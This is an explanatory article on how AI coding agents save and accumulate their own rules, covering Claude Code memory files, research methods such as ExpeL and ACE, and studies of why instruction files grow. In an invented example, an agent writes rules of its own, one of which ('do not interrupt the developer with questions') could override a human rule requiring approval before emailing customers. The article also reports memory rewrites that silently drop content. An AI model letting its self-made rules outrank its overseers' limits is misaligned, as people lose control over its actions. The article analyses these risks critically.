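# What happens when AI agents accumulate rules they wrote themselves

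## How an agent comes to carry its own rules

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. When the model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the harness does so and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A coding agent repeats this loop many times while fixing a single bug.

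Many agents also save lessons in plain language and reread them in later sessions. After a mistake, an agent might save "Run only the tests for the folder you changed". This is a rule, meaning a natural-language instruction that should govern behaviour on more than one occasion. A rule is self-written if the agent composed and saved it, usually after a failure or a correction. Lists of these rules tend to grow. It is not obvious that a model can still follow a long list, or that older and more important instructions influence it as much once newer ones are added.

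### Why the lesson has to be text

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model learns during use has to reach it through the context window, the text it can read at one time, including instructions, conversation and tool results. Each new session starts with a fresh window, which contains nothing from the old one unless a person or program puts it there.

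In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, Leth (2026), a software developer, describes banning a word from the interface of a food-journal app because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver. He replaced the word everywhere but forgot to write the decision down. A few weeks later it reappeared in new text from a session that had no record of the ban. Leth points out that open disagreement would have been easier to handle, because a person can see it and refuse. Here the output looked like ordinary, sensible work.

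The usual remedy is agent memory, which is text saved in one session and made available in later ones. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the term for what the company's model, Claude, learns from experience. A Chinese account of that article, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), says the definition excludes changes to the weights, knowledge gained within one conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a conversation so that work can continue in a new window.

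The word "memory" is a little misleading, because a later session has only a sentence written about the event, much as a new employee might have only a handover note. Anthropic observes that the model has to choose what to keep before it has information about what comes next.

### What Claude Code loads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because it loads rules written by people together with rules written by the model. People write instruction files, normally named `CLAUDE.md`, which hold a project's build commands, conventions and prohibitions. The model writes "auto memory", a folder of notes to itself. Each note has its own topic file and a one-line entry in an index, `MEMORY.md`. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*.

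| Text | Author | When Claude Code loads it | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` in the working folder and the folders above it | People | Start of every session | Loads in full up to 4 MiB; skips a larger file |
| `MEMORY.md` | The model | Start of every session | First 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first |
| Topic files | The model | When the model opens them | — |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | People | When the model works on a file in that subfolder | 4 MiB |
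| Path-scoped rules | People | When the model works on a file that matches a stated pattern | — |

Each new session loads only the first 200 lines of the index. If the model writes a 201st line, the write succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with instructions to shorten the file. Anthropic also recommends keeping `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines because, it says, longer files use up the context window and make the model follow instructions less reliably, but a `CLAUDE.md` many times that size still loads whole.

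Such small limits must reflect a concern about what the model does with the text once it is in the context window, since the window has room for far more. At roughly four characters per token (the unit of text a model processes, often part of a word), 25KB is about 6,000 tokens, and Anthropic notes that several current Claude models support a window of a million tokens.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample session with representative token counts. The system prompt, which contains the product maker's instructions on behaviour and tool use, loads first, at 4,200 tokens. `MEMORY.md` loads next, at 680. Some details of the computer and the available tools follow, then the user's personal `CLAUDE.md` at 320 tokens and the project's at 1,800. The user then types a 45-token request. The saved notes and instruction files together are about sixty times as long as the request.

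An instruction's position matters because models may give different weight to different parts of their input. Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message directly after the system prompt, through the same channel as the requests that people type. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* says that instructions in the system prompt carry more weight. The documentation describes both `CLAUDE.md` and the notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and usually tries to comply, but the software does not force it to. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed moments and can block a command regardless of what the model has decided.

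During a long session, Claude Code may compact the conversation into a summary. It then reloads the main `CLAUDE.md` and the notes from disk, so they remain available after the conversation is summarized. Path-scoped rules return only when the model next works with a matching file.

Other coding agents use similar files, often named `AGENTS.md`. *Agent READMEs* (2025) surveyed 2,303 of these files from 1,925 software projects, covering Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Most of the content is practical, with 62.3% of files containing build and run commands and only 14.5% containing anything on security. Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` since version 2.1.277, which Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, but by default only where a project has no `CLAUDE.md`. In *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Sarajčić (2026) objects to agents sharing one file, because planning, building and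 reviewing agents have different jobs. An order to change nothing suits a reviewer but keeps a builder from doing its job. The objection applies at least as strongly to self-written rules, since an agent that learns a lesson in one job may read it back in another.

Human and machine authorship also overlap more than the table suggests. The command `/init` has the model explore a project and draft a `CLAUDE.md`, which a person then reviews, so a rule's location is weak evidence of who wrote it.

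### From a mistake to a rule

In an invented example, an agent looks after the ticket shop of a small theatre. The theatre's developer asks it to correct the date format on printed tickets. The agent edits one file and then runs every test in the project, which takes forty minutes and blocks a machine that two other people need. The developer writes, "Next time, just run the tests for the folder you changed."

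Claude Code's automatic notes come in four types: facts about the user, feedback, facts about ongoing work, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. A correction counts as feedback, and the model saves a topic file for this one because it judges that the correction will be useful again. The layout below, which records a reason along with the rule, follows a sample in Engineering Playbook's *CLAUDE.md and Memory Files*.

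```
---
name: test-scope
description: Run only the tests for the folder you changed
type: feedback
---
Run only the tests for the folder you changed.
Why: the full suite takes forty minutes and blocks the
shared test machine.
How to apply: after an edit, run that folder's tests and stop.
```

The model also adds one line to `MEMORY.md` with the file's name and description. One correction can be enough for an automatic note, whereas Anthropic's *Give Claude context* suggests that people who maintain a `CLAUDE.md` add a line when Claude has got something wrong twice.

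On Thursday the developer opens a new session and asks for a change to the seating plan. The context window contains the index line but none of Tuesday's conversation. The agent makes the change, follows the rule by running the seating tests, and finishes in three minutes.

The agent never opened the topic file because the index line seemed sufficient, so it didn't see the reason for the rule, which was a slow suite on a shared machine. Suppose that in spring the theatre buys a faster machine and the full suite takes two minutes. The note is now a stale rule, one that was right when written but no longer fits the facts, and the model can't tell this from the index line. The original conversation may also be gone, because Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or the model edits or removes them.

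The rule can also fail to reach a session that needs it. If the agent hands part of a job to a general-purpose subagent, which has its own context window, the subagent loads `CLAUDE.md` but not the main session's notes, so it may well run the full suite again.

### Ten rules and two ways to score them

By summer the ticket agent works under ten rules. The developer wrote the first three, in `CLAUDE.md`. The other seven are the agent's own.

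1. Never charge a real payment card.
2. Never email ticket holders without a person's approval.
3. Run the full test suite before every release.
4. Run only the tests for the folder you changed.
5. Write every price with two decimal places.
6. Give times on the 24-hour clock.
7. Keep reports to the developer under 150 words.
8. List every changed file in the report.
9. Do not interrupt the developer with questions.
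10. If a seat map looks wrong, check the balcony file first.

The rules against charging cards and sending unapproved email are core directives, which should hold whatever else the list contains. The line about the balcony file is closer to advice and helps only when a seat map looks wrong. The 150-word limit, by contrast, applies to every report the agent writes.

A rule can always apply without always being in the model's context. Advice about seat maps can safely stay in a topic file until a seat map goes wrong, but a limit on every report can't, because no particular event would prompt the model to look it up. Loading every rule at the start avoids this problem, but then even sessions that don't involve seat maps load the advice about them. Retrieving rules on demand keeps the context short, though a rule may be missing when it applies.

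Researchers measure obedience to such a list in two ways, which can give very different results. Per-rule compliance is the share of individual rules that a response obeys, usually averaged over many responses. All-rules compliance is the share of responses that obey every rule. Suppose all ten rules apply to each of ten jobs. If the agent breaks one rule in every job, per-rule compliance is 90% and all-rules compliance is zero. If it instead obeys every rule in nine jobs and breaks all ten in the other, both figures are 90%.

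A common rough estimate assumes that the model follows each rule with the same probability p and that its failures are independent. All-rules compliance, the chance that it follows all n rules, is then p^n. If p is 90%, all-rules compliance is about 35% for ten rules. If p is 99%, it is about 90% for ten rules and 37% for a hundred. All-rules compliance therefore falls as the list grows even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before, so a drop does not by itself show that the extra rules confused the model. The independence assumption is also a simplification, because a model that loses track of one formatting rule may lose track of the others at the same time.

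Neither measure weights rules by importance. If an agent obeyed nine rules but charged a real card in every job, breaking the tenth, its per-rule compliance would still be 90%. Scorers must also decide how to count conditional rules. On days without a release, they can either leave out a rule that applies "before every release" or treat it as obeyed.

Both measures work for any list, whoever wrote it, but a result for one kind of list may not hold for another. Much of the best evidence concerns rules that people or experimenters wrote. An experimenter can choose rules that are short, checkable and compatible with each other, but each of the ticket agent's seven notes came from a single incident, and nobody compared it with the others.

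Four things may go wrong as that list grows. There may be more rules than the model can follow in one task. The core directives may also weaken, for example if the ban on charging real cards loses force as one line among a hundred about decimals and clock formats. Rules may also conflict. A report that lists sixty changed files will not fit into 150 words, and on release day the rule to run the full test suite contradicts the rule to run only one folder's tests. Finally, the model may be confused about which rule takes priority. If the theatre cancels a show on a busy evening, one rule requires a person's approval before the agent emails the audience, and another forbids interrupting the developer with questions. The developer wrote the first as a safety limit and the agent wrote the second after a complaint, but the model may miss this difference because both appear as sentences in the same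 context window.

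## How agents write and revise their rules

The ticket agent turned one complaint into a lasting rule. The process has six steps: the agent acts, gets feedback, reflects on what went wrong, proposes a rule, merges it into the saved list, and reloads the list the next time it works. In outline, with M for the list:

```
M = empty
for each task:
    attempt  = act(task, M)          # M is in the context window
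    feedback = evaluate(attempt)     # a test, a score, a comment
    lesson   = reflect(attempt, feedback)
    M        = merge(M, lesson)
```

A language model usually acts, reflects and merges, with a different prompt for each step, and sometimes it also evaluates the attempt. Most published designs share this loop. They differ mainly in where the feedback comes from and what `merge` does, and both choices strongly affect whether the list of rules helps.

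### Early designs: Reflexion and ExpeL

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent can retry a single task. After each failed attempt, it writes a short note on the cause and adds it to its memory, which drops the oldest note when full. The limit was usually one to three notes because context windows were small at the time.

In one test from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for the lamp and failed the task. The agent then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp first. On its second attempt, it finished in three actions.

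A note about desk 1 is useful only in that room, so it is barely a rule in the sense used here. Such notes did help the agent when it retried a task. With GPT-3, the reflecting agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 consecutive trials, while an agent that only retried stopped improving after about six trials. More recently, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reimplements the method with a memory of three notes.

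Reflection can also make an agent perform worse. On 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without tests, it solved 52%. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons from one task to another, which makes them rules proper. Their agent first practises on training tasks, with retries, so that many tasks yield both a failed and a successful attempt. GPT-4 then compares these attempts, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and revises the list with four operations:

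- ADD inserts a new rule with a count of 2.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by 1.
- UPVOTE expresses agreement and raises the count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE expresses disagreement and lowers the count by 1. At zero, the program removes the rule.

The model can't delete a rule outright. In each pass it can perform up to four operations, but no more than one on any existing rule. The table applies the method to an invented list of rules for the ticket agent, in which rule C repeats rule B.

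| Pass | Operations | A: Run only the changed folder's tests | B: If a seat map looks wrong, check the balcony file | C: Look at the balcony file when seats are misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD A, ADD B | 2 | 2 | — |
| 2 | UPVOTE A, ADD C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | EDIT B to say "check first", DOWNVOTE C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | DOWNVOTE C | 3 | 3 | Removed |

A rule's count is therefore 2, plus its upvotes and edits, minus its downvotes. This system can remove a new duplicate quickly, but it is slow to remove an old rule that has become outdated. If rule A collects ten upvotes before the theatre buys its faster machine, its count is 12, and removing it takes at least twelve more passes. The count measures how often a model has agreed with the rule, which may differ from how often the rule has helped.

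The rules helped on the whole. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, a GPT-3.5 agent's success rate rose from 28% to 36% with the rules alone, and to 39% when the agent also saw examples of its own past successes. A version with ten rules that the researchers wrote by hand reached only 32%. When Zhao and colleagues also fed the agent's own reflections into the rule-writing step, success fell to 29%, possibly because some reflections contained invented explanations.

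The published sample lists contain 13, 20 and 15 rules. The 15-rule list is for a simulated online shop. Nine of its rules begin with "Always", and six are differently worded instructions to select the right product option, so voting evidently did not remove all the repetition.

### Rewriting the whole list

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, did without a separate training phase, so the agent learns while it answers the test questions themselves. In the basic version, after the agent gives answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, a "curator" writes out the entire memory again:

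Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The curator is the same model with a different prompt. It doesn't see the correct answers, so it has to judge whether an answer is worth learning from. When it merges new material into the memory, it can combine, correct or drop anything there, and an entry survives only if the model writes it out again.

In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% with a version of the method that also retrieved similar past questions. Early on, the model found a short Python program that tries every combination, and saved it for reuse. With the same instructions and an empty memory, GPT-4o reached only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found such a program, and its success rate moved from 12% to 14%.

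Results elsewhere were more mixed. On 30 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 23% to 50%. The new instructions alone, without the memory, raised it to 37%, so the memory added about four correct answers. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 53% to 44% with the basic version. Much of the content in these memories was code, formulas and methods, so the results are better evidence about reusing knowledge than about following standing instructions.

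Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that when the curator rewrote the text, it sometimes added a remark that the previous content was still there instead of copying out the old entries. The program then saved the new text over the old, so those entries were lost.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a far more drastic case. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email and payments. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no memory.

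They call this context collapse and argue that any method that asks a model to rewrite everything it has accumulated is at risk. They report a single example and don't estimate how often collapse happens. In their main comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet still scored 65.5% on AppWorld's ordinary tasks, slightly ahead of the agent without memory. Some later methods keep rewriting but add safeguards. For example, *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of a memory at a time and lets the model reread the original session records.

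Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower way to lose detail, which they call brevity bias. Programs that improve prompts by repeatedly rewriting them tend to end up with short, general wording. The paper's example, from earlier research on generating software tests, is the instruction "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That is sound advice for any project, but it gives a competent model almost no new information. The ticket agent's equivalent would be "Test changes efficiently", which omits both the folder and the slow shared machine. A person might notice a collapse from the file size alone, but each step of this gradual shortening can look like good editing.

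### Adding one item at a time

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, is Zhang and colleagues' answer to both problems. It treats the memory as a collection of separate items and never asks a model to reproduce the old ones. Each item has an identifier and two counters. The ticket agent's test rule might look like this:

```
[tests-00004] helpful=6 harmful=1 ::
Run only the tests for the folder you changed.
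```

ACE divides the work among three roles, which the same model can fill:

```
attempt, used  = Generator(task, M)
lesson, labels = Reflector(attempt, feedback, used)
update the helpful and harmful counts from labels
M = M + Curator(lesson, M)          # new items only
merge near-duplicates; prune if M is too long
```

The Generator attempts the task and notes which items it used. The Reflector works out what went wrong and labels those items helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator then proposes whatever is missing from the list, and ordinary code adds it. In an example from the ACE prompts, an agent had to calculate how much money its user had sent to roommates since the start of the year. It guessed who the roommates were from the payment descriptions and got 79 instead of 1,068. The resulting item is an instruction to look up relationships in the phone's contacts.

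These counters improve on ExpeL's votes because they record what happened when the agent used an item, but deletion is still weak. The published Curator prompts offer only one operation, ADD, so the model that reads the whole list cannot delete a bad item. Instead, the code merges items with similar meanings and can prune old or unhelpful ones when the list reaches a size limit. To find similar items, the code compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This should catch two versions of the balcony rule. It is less suited to catching contradictions, since "run the full test suite" and "run only one folder's tests" are about the same subject even though they conflict.

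The AppWorld results below are for DeepSeek-V3.1, which filled all three roles. "Offline" means the agent built its list from training tasks and then took the test. "Online" means it updated the list during the test. Each score averages four completion rates.

| Method | When it learned | Correct solutions available while learning? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no added context | — | — | 42.4% |
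| Worked examples in the prompt | Offline | Yes | 46.0% |
| GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser | Offline | Yes | 46.4% |
| ACE | Offline | Yes | 59.4% |
| ACE | Offline | No | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Online | No | 51.9% |
| ACE | Online | No | 56.1% |
| ACE, starting from an offline list | Online | No | 59.5% |

This is the strongest published case that a long, accumulated list can help. The model wrote the items itself, and in the offline test it then faced new tasks. Its gain of 17 points was about four times that of the prompt optimiser. It got most of that gain without being shown correct solutions, because in AppWorld the agent can see whether its code ran or failed. The headline online score of 59.5% includes a head start from offline training, so the fairer comparison is 56.1% against Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9%.

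ACE improved scores for more than one model and in more than one subject. With GPT-5.1, its online version raised the average on AppWorld's ordinary tasks from 54.2% to 65.8%. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 75.2% to 90.2%.

A further experiment isolated the merge step. On AppWorld's ordinary tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7% with no list, 67.3% when ACE rewrote the whole list each time, and 76.2% when ACE added new items separately. Most of the gain therefore depended on leaving the old items unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models, unlike many people, do better with long, detailed guidance than with a concise summary, because they can pick out the relevant parts themselves.

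### How much depends on feedback and length

ACE does less well when the agent can't find out whether it was right. In FiNER, one of its financial tests, the model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a list. When it learned online with ACE, its score rose to 76.7% if it could see the correct labels and fell to 67.3% if it couldn't. With Dynamic Cheatsheet and no correct labels, the score also fell, to 68.3%. The same thing happened in the Reflexion experiment without tests, where the agent also learned from mistaken judgements of its own work.

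Occasional bad lessons did much less damage than constant ones. Zhang and colleagues had the Reflector produce harmful advice during offline training on FiNER. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful advice, 76.1% when it came at every fifth step, and 66.7% when it came at every step.

There is less evidence that longer lists help than that keeping detail helps. When Zhang and colleagues limited the FiNER list to 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 78.6%, and with a limit of 100,000 it was 78.3%. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, found a similar result running ACE on FiNER with DeepSeek-V3.1. The model scored 71% after one pass through the training data, when the list had 12,000 tokens, and 70% at the end, when it had 79,000.

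In Ye and colleagues' rerun across five subjects, ACE scored higher on average than both Dynamic Cheatsheet and GEPA, but not on every task. In online diagnosis from patients' descriptions of symptoms, ACE scored 62.3%, slightly below the model with no list, while Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 73.1%. Ye and colleagues had a reason to make ACE's growth look bad, because they were promoting a rival method, which reached 75% on FiNER with 20,000 tokens. But Zhang and colleagues' own size test points the same way.

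Another difference is that ACE stores optional advice, while the ticket agent has rules it must obey. Under ACE's AppWorld prompt, the model is supposed to use only the relevant items and otherwise rely on its own judgement. The experiments measure how many tasks the agent completes, not whether it follows each rule. A long list of optional advice can be useful even if the model overlooks most of it on any given task. But if the ticket agent overlooks the ban on charging real cards, it has failed, however well it does the rest of the job.

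### A trial in a working software team

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), Aggarwal and Ghalaty of Microsoft describe a list closer to the ticket agent's. They used coding agents on a platform of more than 35 connected services. When someone accepted a review comment on the agent's code, the engineer responsible asked whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the comment became a rule in a shared instruction file, which every later session loaded.

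The file began with five behavioural rules, had 18 after three weeks, and gained no more in the fourth. It also gained at least 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist for the agent to go through before submitting work. Together with one developer's personal rules, the saved text came to 4,809 words, or about 6,250 tokens.

These 18 rules were only partly self-written. Seven came from human reviewers, four from automated reviewers, three from failures in live systems and four from the agents' own analysis. People also decided what entered the shared file, whereas Claude Code's automatic notes are saved without that check.

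Aggarwal and Ghalaty's main claim is that no mistake recurred once a rule prohibited it. They tracked nine kinds of mistake over 11 working sessions and counted 74 "exposures". They count each session after a rule was added as an exposure, so a rule from the third session has eight, whether or not the agent had any occasion to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 sessions consisted mainly of writing code, while others went to reviewing code or investigating incidents.

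Even if all 74 had been independent opportunities, zero recurrences would be compatible with a true recurrence rate of up to about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the agent would have repeated these mistakes without the rules. Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge this and call the result observational. They add that it covers four weeks at one organisation, mostly in one programming language.

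Their second claim is that reviewers could spend more of their time on design. Reviewers reported a change, and only 14% of comments in 36 code reviews concerned mechanical errors or style, but again there is no matching figure from before the rules existed.

Even this short list contained a contradiction. Rule 1 required the agent to close every disposable resource after use, but rule 8 prohibited it from closing a certain kind of web connection, because the surrounding software manages those itself. A person noticed the clash during a code review, and the team narrowed rule 1 to allow the exception. They kept both rules, in line with the project's stated design principle that people may add and refine rules but not remove them.

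## Why the list keeps growing

Unlike the Microsoft team, most projects allow deletions, but their lists tend to grow anyway. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks individual rules through the edit histories of instruction files in 1,867 public software projects to find out when rules disappear and why so many stay.

### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

Chakrabarti took the projects from the list behind *Agent READMEs* and split every version of every file into single instructions, roughly one per imperative clause. A program then looked for each instruction in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. In a hand-checked sample, the program made no false matches and found 93% of the true ones. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes, measured in commits (saved sets of changes) that touched the file.

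On average, files ended up with 226% more instructions than their first versions had, but some very fast-growing files pull that average up. The median file grew by only about 19%, and about 27% of the projects lost instructions overall. At the last recorded version, the median file held 39 instructions, and one in ten held 131 or more.

Most instructions were removed in bulk rather than one at a time. Of roughly 125,000 removals, 67.2% happened in mass rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three-quarters of the instructions in a file that had five or more. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. About 5% of the commit messages mentioned that the file had become too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

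Files began growing again after a rewrite. For 52 files, the history covers ten commits on either side of the first rewrite. The median file had been growing by 2.8% per commit, lost 73.1% of its instructions in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. The rate was higher afterward partly because the file was smaller. A file that followed these medians and had 100 instructions just before the rewrite would have gained 21 instructions over the ten commits before it (from 79 to 100) and 12 over the ten commits after it (from 27 to 39).

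Some of the regrowth came from people or agents adding back rules that the file had held before. In 60% of those cases, a rewrite had removed the rule. New instructions can also refill a file quickly. *We cut CLAUDE.md to 33KB. Eighteen days later it was 45KB again* (rulestack, 2026) describes a shop whose agent added each new standing order from the owner to its freshly shortened file and deleted nothing.

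### Why adding is easier than deleting

When the theatre's developer complained about the forty-minute test run, the ticket agent recorded the lesson in one line, "Run only the tests for the folder you changed." Deleting that line a year later is harder than adding it, because whoever edits the file has to judge what would go wrong without it. An editor who doesn't know about the complaint won't know to check whether the full suite is still slow, and has to guess or experiment.

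Testing rules by removing them one at a time can mislead the developer. Suppose the list contains two differently worded rules about checking the balcony file. If the developer removes either one, the agent still checks the file, so each looks unnecessary. If the developer removes both, the agent stops checking. To rule out every such interaction, the developer would have to test every subset of the list, or 2ⁿ subsets for n rules. That is 1,024 tests for the ticket agent's ten rules and about 550 billion for the median file's 39.

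Developers can avoid the exponential amount of testing that Chakrabarti emphasizes, because nobody needs to carry out an exhaustive audit. The developer could remove one rule, test the agent, put the rule back if the agent fails, and then try the next rule on the remaining list. One pass over 39 rules takes 39 rounds of testing and would never remove both balcony rules. It might miss the shortest possible list, but it would find a shorter one that still works. Chakrabarti used a similar one-at-a-time check to trim the reference lists in his own experiments.

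Even a single round of fair testing can take many jobs, though, because models behave differently from run to run and some rules matter only once in a thousand sessions. When a job does fail, it is rarely clear which rule was responsible. Keeping an unnecessary rule does slight, unnoticed harm on every job, but deleting a rule that was needed can cause an obvious failure. A maintainer who has forgotten the reason for a rule can therefore reasonably leave it alone.

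Chakrabarti calls the result "catastrophic remembering". The name reverses catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while it trains on new tasks.

### How a share of the rules can stay forever

The argument has a mathematical form. The deletion hazard, h(a), is the chance that a rule still in the list at age a is deleted at that revision, with age counted in commits. Chakrabarti assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only when two conditions hold: the reason for it is still recoverable, and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. If ρ(a) is the probability of the first and s(a) the probability of the second, then

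h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

If each commit erases the same fraction of the reasons still remembered, then ρ(a) = e^(−ba), where b is the rate of forgetting. If s stays constant, the hazard is s·e^(−ba), which decays geometrically, meaning that it shrinks by the same proportion with every commit.

A rule reaches age a only by surviving every revision on the way, so its chance of survival is

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

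When the hazards are small, this product is close to e raised to the power of minus their sum. If the hazard never changes, the sum grows without limit and survival falls towards zero, so every rule is eventually removed. If the hazard decays geometrically, the sum approaches h(1)/(1 − e^(−b)), so survival levels off above zero.

Chakrabarti estimated b at 0.222 and s at 0.072 from the edit histories. The hazard at the first commit is 0.072 × e^(−0.222), or about 0.058, and each later hazard is about 80% of the one before. The hazards add up to 0.058/0.199, or about 0.29, so roughly three-quarters of rules survive (e^(−0.29) ≈ 0.75). The exact product is 74.5%.

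| Age in commits | Deletion hazard, decaying | Rules surviving | Rules surviving if the hazard stayed at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% | 55.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.8% | 30.5% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 74.5% | 5.1% |

If each commit added one rule, a list with a constant hazard of 5.8% would settle at about 17 rules, because at that length deletions match additions. With the decaying hazard, the list would keep gaining about three rules for every four commits indefinitely.

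The 74.5% figure leaves out mass rewrites, so it is the share of rules that nobody would ever delete individually. It is also sensitive to how fast the hazard of deletion falls. In Chakrabarti's smoothed estimate across all files, for ages up to 50 commits, the hazard falls by only about 4% per commit. At that rate, with the same starting hazard, about 25% of rules would stay forever.

The claim that some rules would last forever is an extrapolation, because no file is old enough to test it directly. A Weibull curve, another standard shape for survival data, also has a falling hazard here, but its hazards add up without limit, so the list would eventually level off. It fitted the histories less well than the geometric curve, with an R² of 0.29 against 0.82 (1 would be a perfect fit). The evidence that older rules are less likely to be deleted is much stronger than the evidence for the exact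 share that would last.

### Other reasons for a falling hazard

Forgetting is only one possible cause. Chakrabarti compared it with four others.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go stale as requirements change | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls |
| The file's subject drifts away from its older rules | Hazard rises with age, whoever is editing | Hazard falls, and people delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's |
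| Weak rules die young and leave sturdier ones | A curve for a mixed population fits well | It fits worse than a constant hazard |
| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a longer file | The number of deletions stays level as the file grows | Deletions rise, though less than in proportion to length |

The case against staleness is weaker than the table suggests, because a maintainer can repair a stale rule without deleting it, and Chakrabarti's matching program would usually count a lightly edited rule as a survivor. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files against the code. When a code change made a mention wrong, maintainers fixed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit. People evidently do maintain these files where the error is easy to see.

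They do less about rules that are harder to check. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code broke 33 of them on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

The most serious rival explanation is that authors remove weak rules early. An author may delete a new rule that misfires at once, so the rules that remain may be better. The curve for this explanation fitted badly in Chakrabarti's main analysis, but when he combined the projects by a second statistical method, its fit came much closer to that of geometric decay, with an R² of 0.54 against 0.66.

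Other evidence fits both accounts. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 commits, *Agent READMEs* found that the median time since the file's previous edit was 0.8 hours for edits deleting whole sections, 16.6 hours for edits deleting single lines, and 36.7 hours for all commits. The sample had only 19 deletions, but people seem to delete mainly when tidying recent text, either because they remember why they wrote it or because they have just noticed a mistake. Likewise, people may delete their own rules more often because they remember the reasons for them, or because they feel freer to delete them.

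Limited effort could explain part of the decline, since a file with twice as many rules had only about 67% more deletions per commit. It can't explain all of it, because the hazard still fell with age among files of similar size. The larger file had just 10% more additions, so if both proportions held as a file kept growing, deletions would eventually catch up with additions. This is hard to reconcile with Chakrabarti's claim that the growth has no bound.

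The theory also assumes that the files rarely give reasons for their rules. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions. Files that had ever contained such a phrase were rewritten 33% less often, after adjusting for size and age. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used language models to read the statements and judged that 74.0% of directives gave no reason. A keyword search misses reasons phrased in other ways, but most rules lacked a reason by either count.

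### What other edit histories add

Chakrabarti borrowed the form of his hazard model from sociologists who study written rules in organisations. By his account, Xueguang Zhou modelled rule change in 1993 as a random process whose rate depends on the rule's age, and Martin Schulz found in 1998 that new rules appear more slowly as the number of existing rules grows. Zhou and Schulz later wrote *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000) with James March, which covers how rules are created, revised and suspended.

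Additions to instruction files rose slightly with file length, so these files don't show the slowdown that Schulz found. One possible reason is that an organisation usually has to discuss and approve a rule, whereas an agent can write one in seconds.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, November 2026) also found more additions than deletions. It counted 4,297 additions and 1,099 deletions of section headings across 448 files. Additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 subject categories, from build commands to security. A heading can cover many rules, so these counts would miss a rule deleted from a section that kept its heading.

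In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,540 changes to individual rules in projects that use AI code editors such as Cursor. Of these, 296 were deletions. They could establish the reason for 511 changes, and only nine of those were meant to clear out obsolete or redundant rules. Another 32 were responses to a model's mistakes. In 22 of those, the developer did what the ticket agent does after each complaint and added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one.

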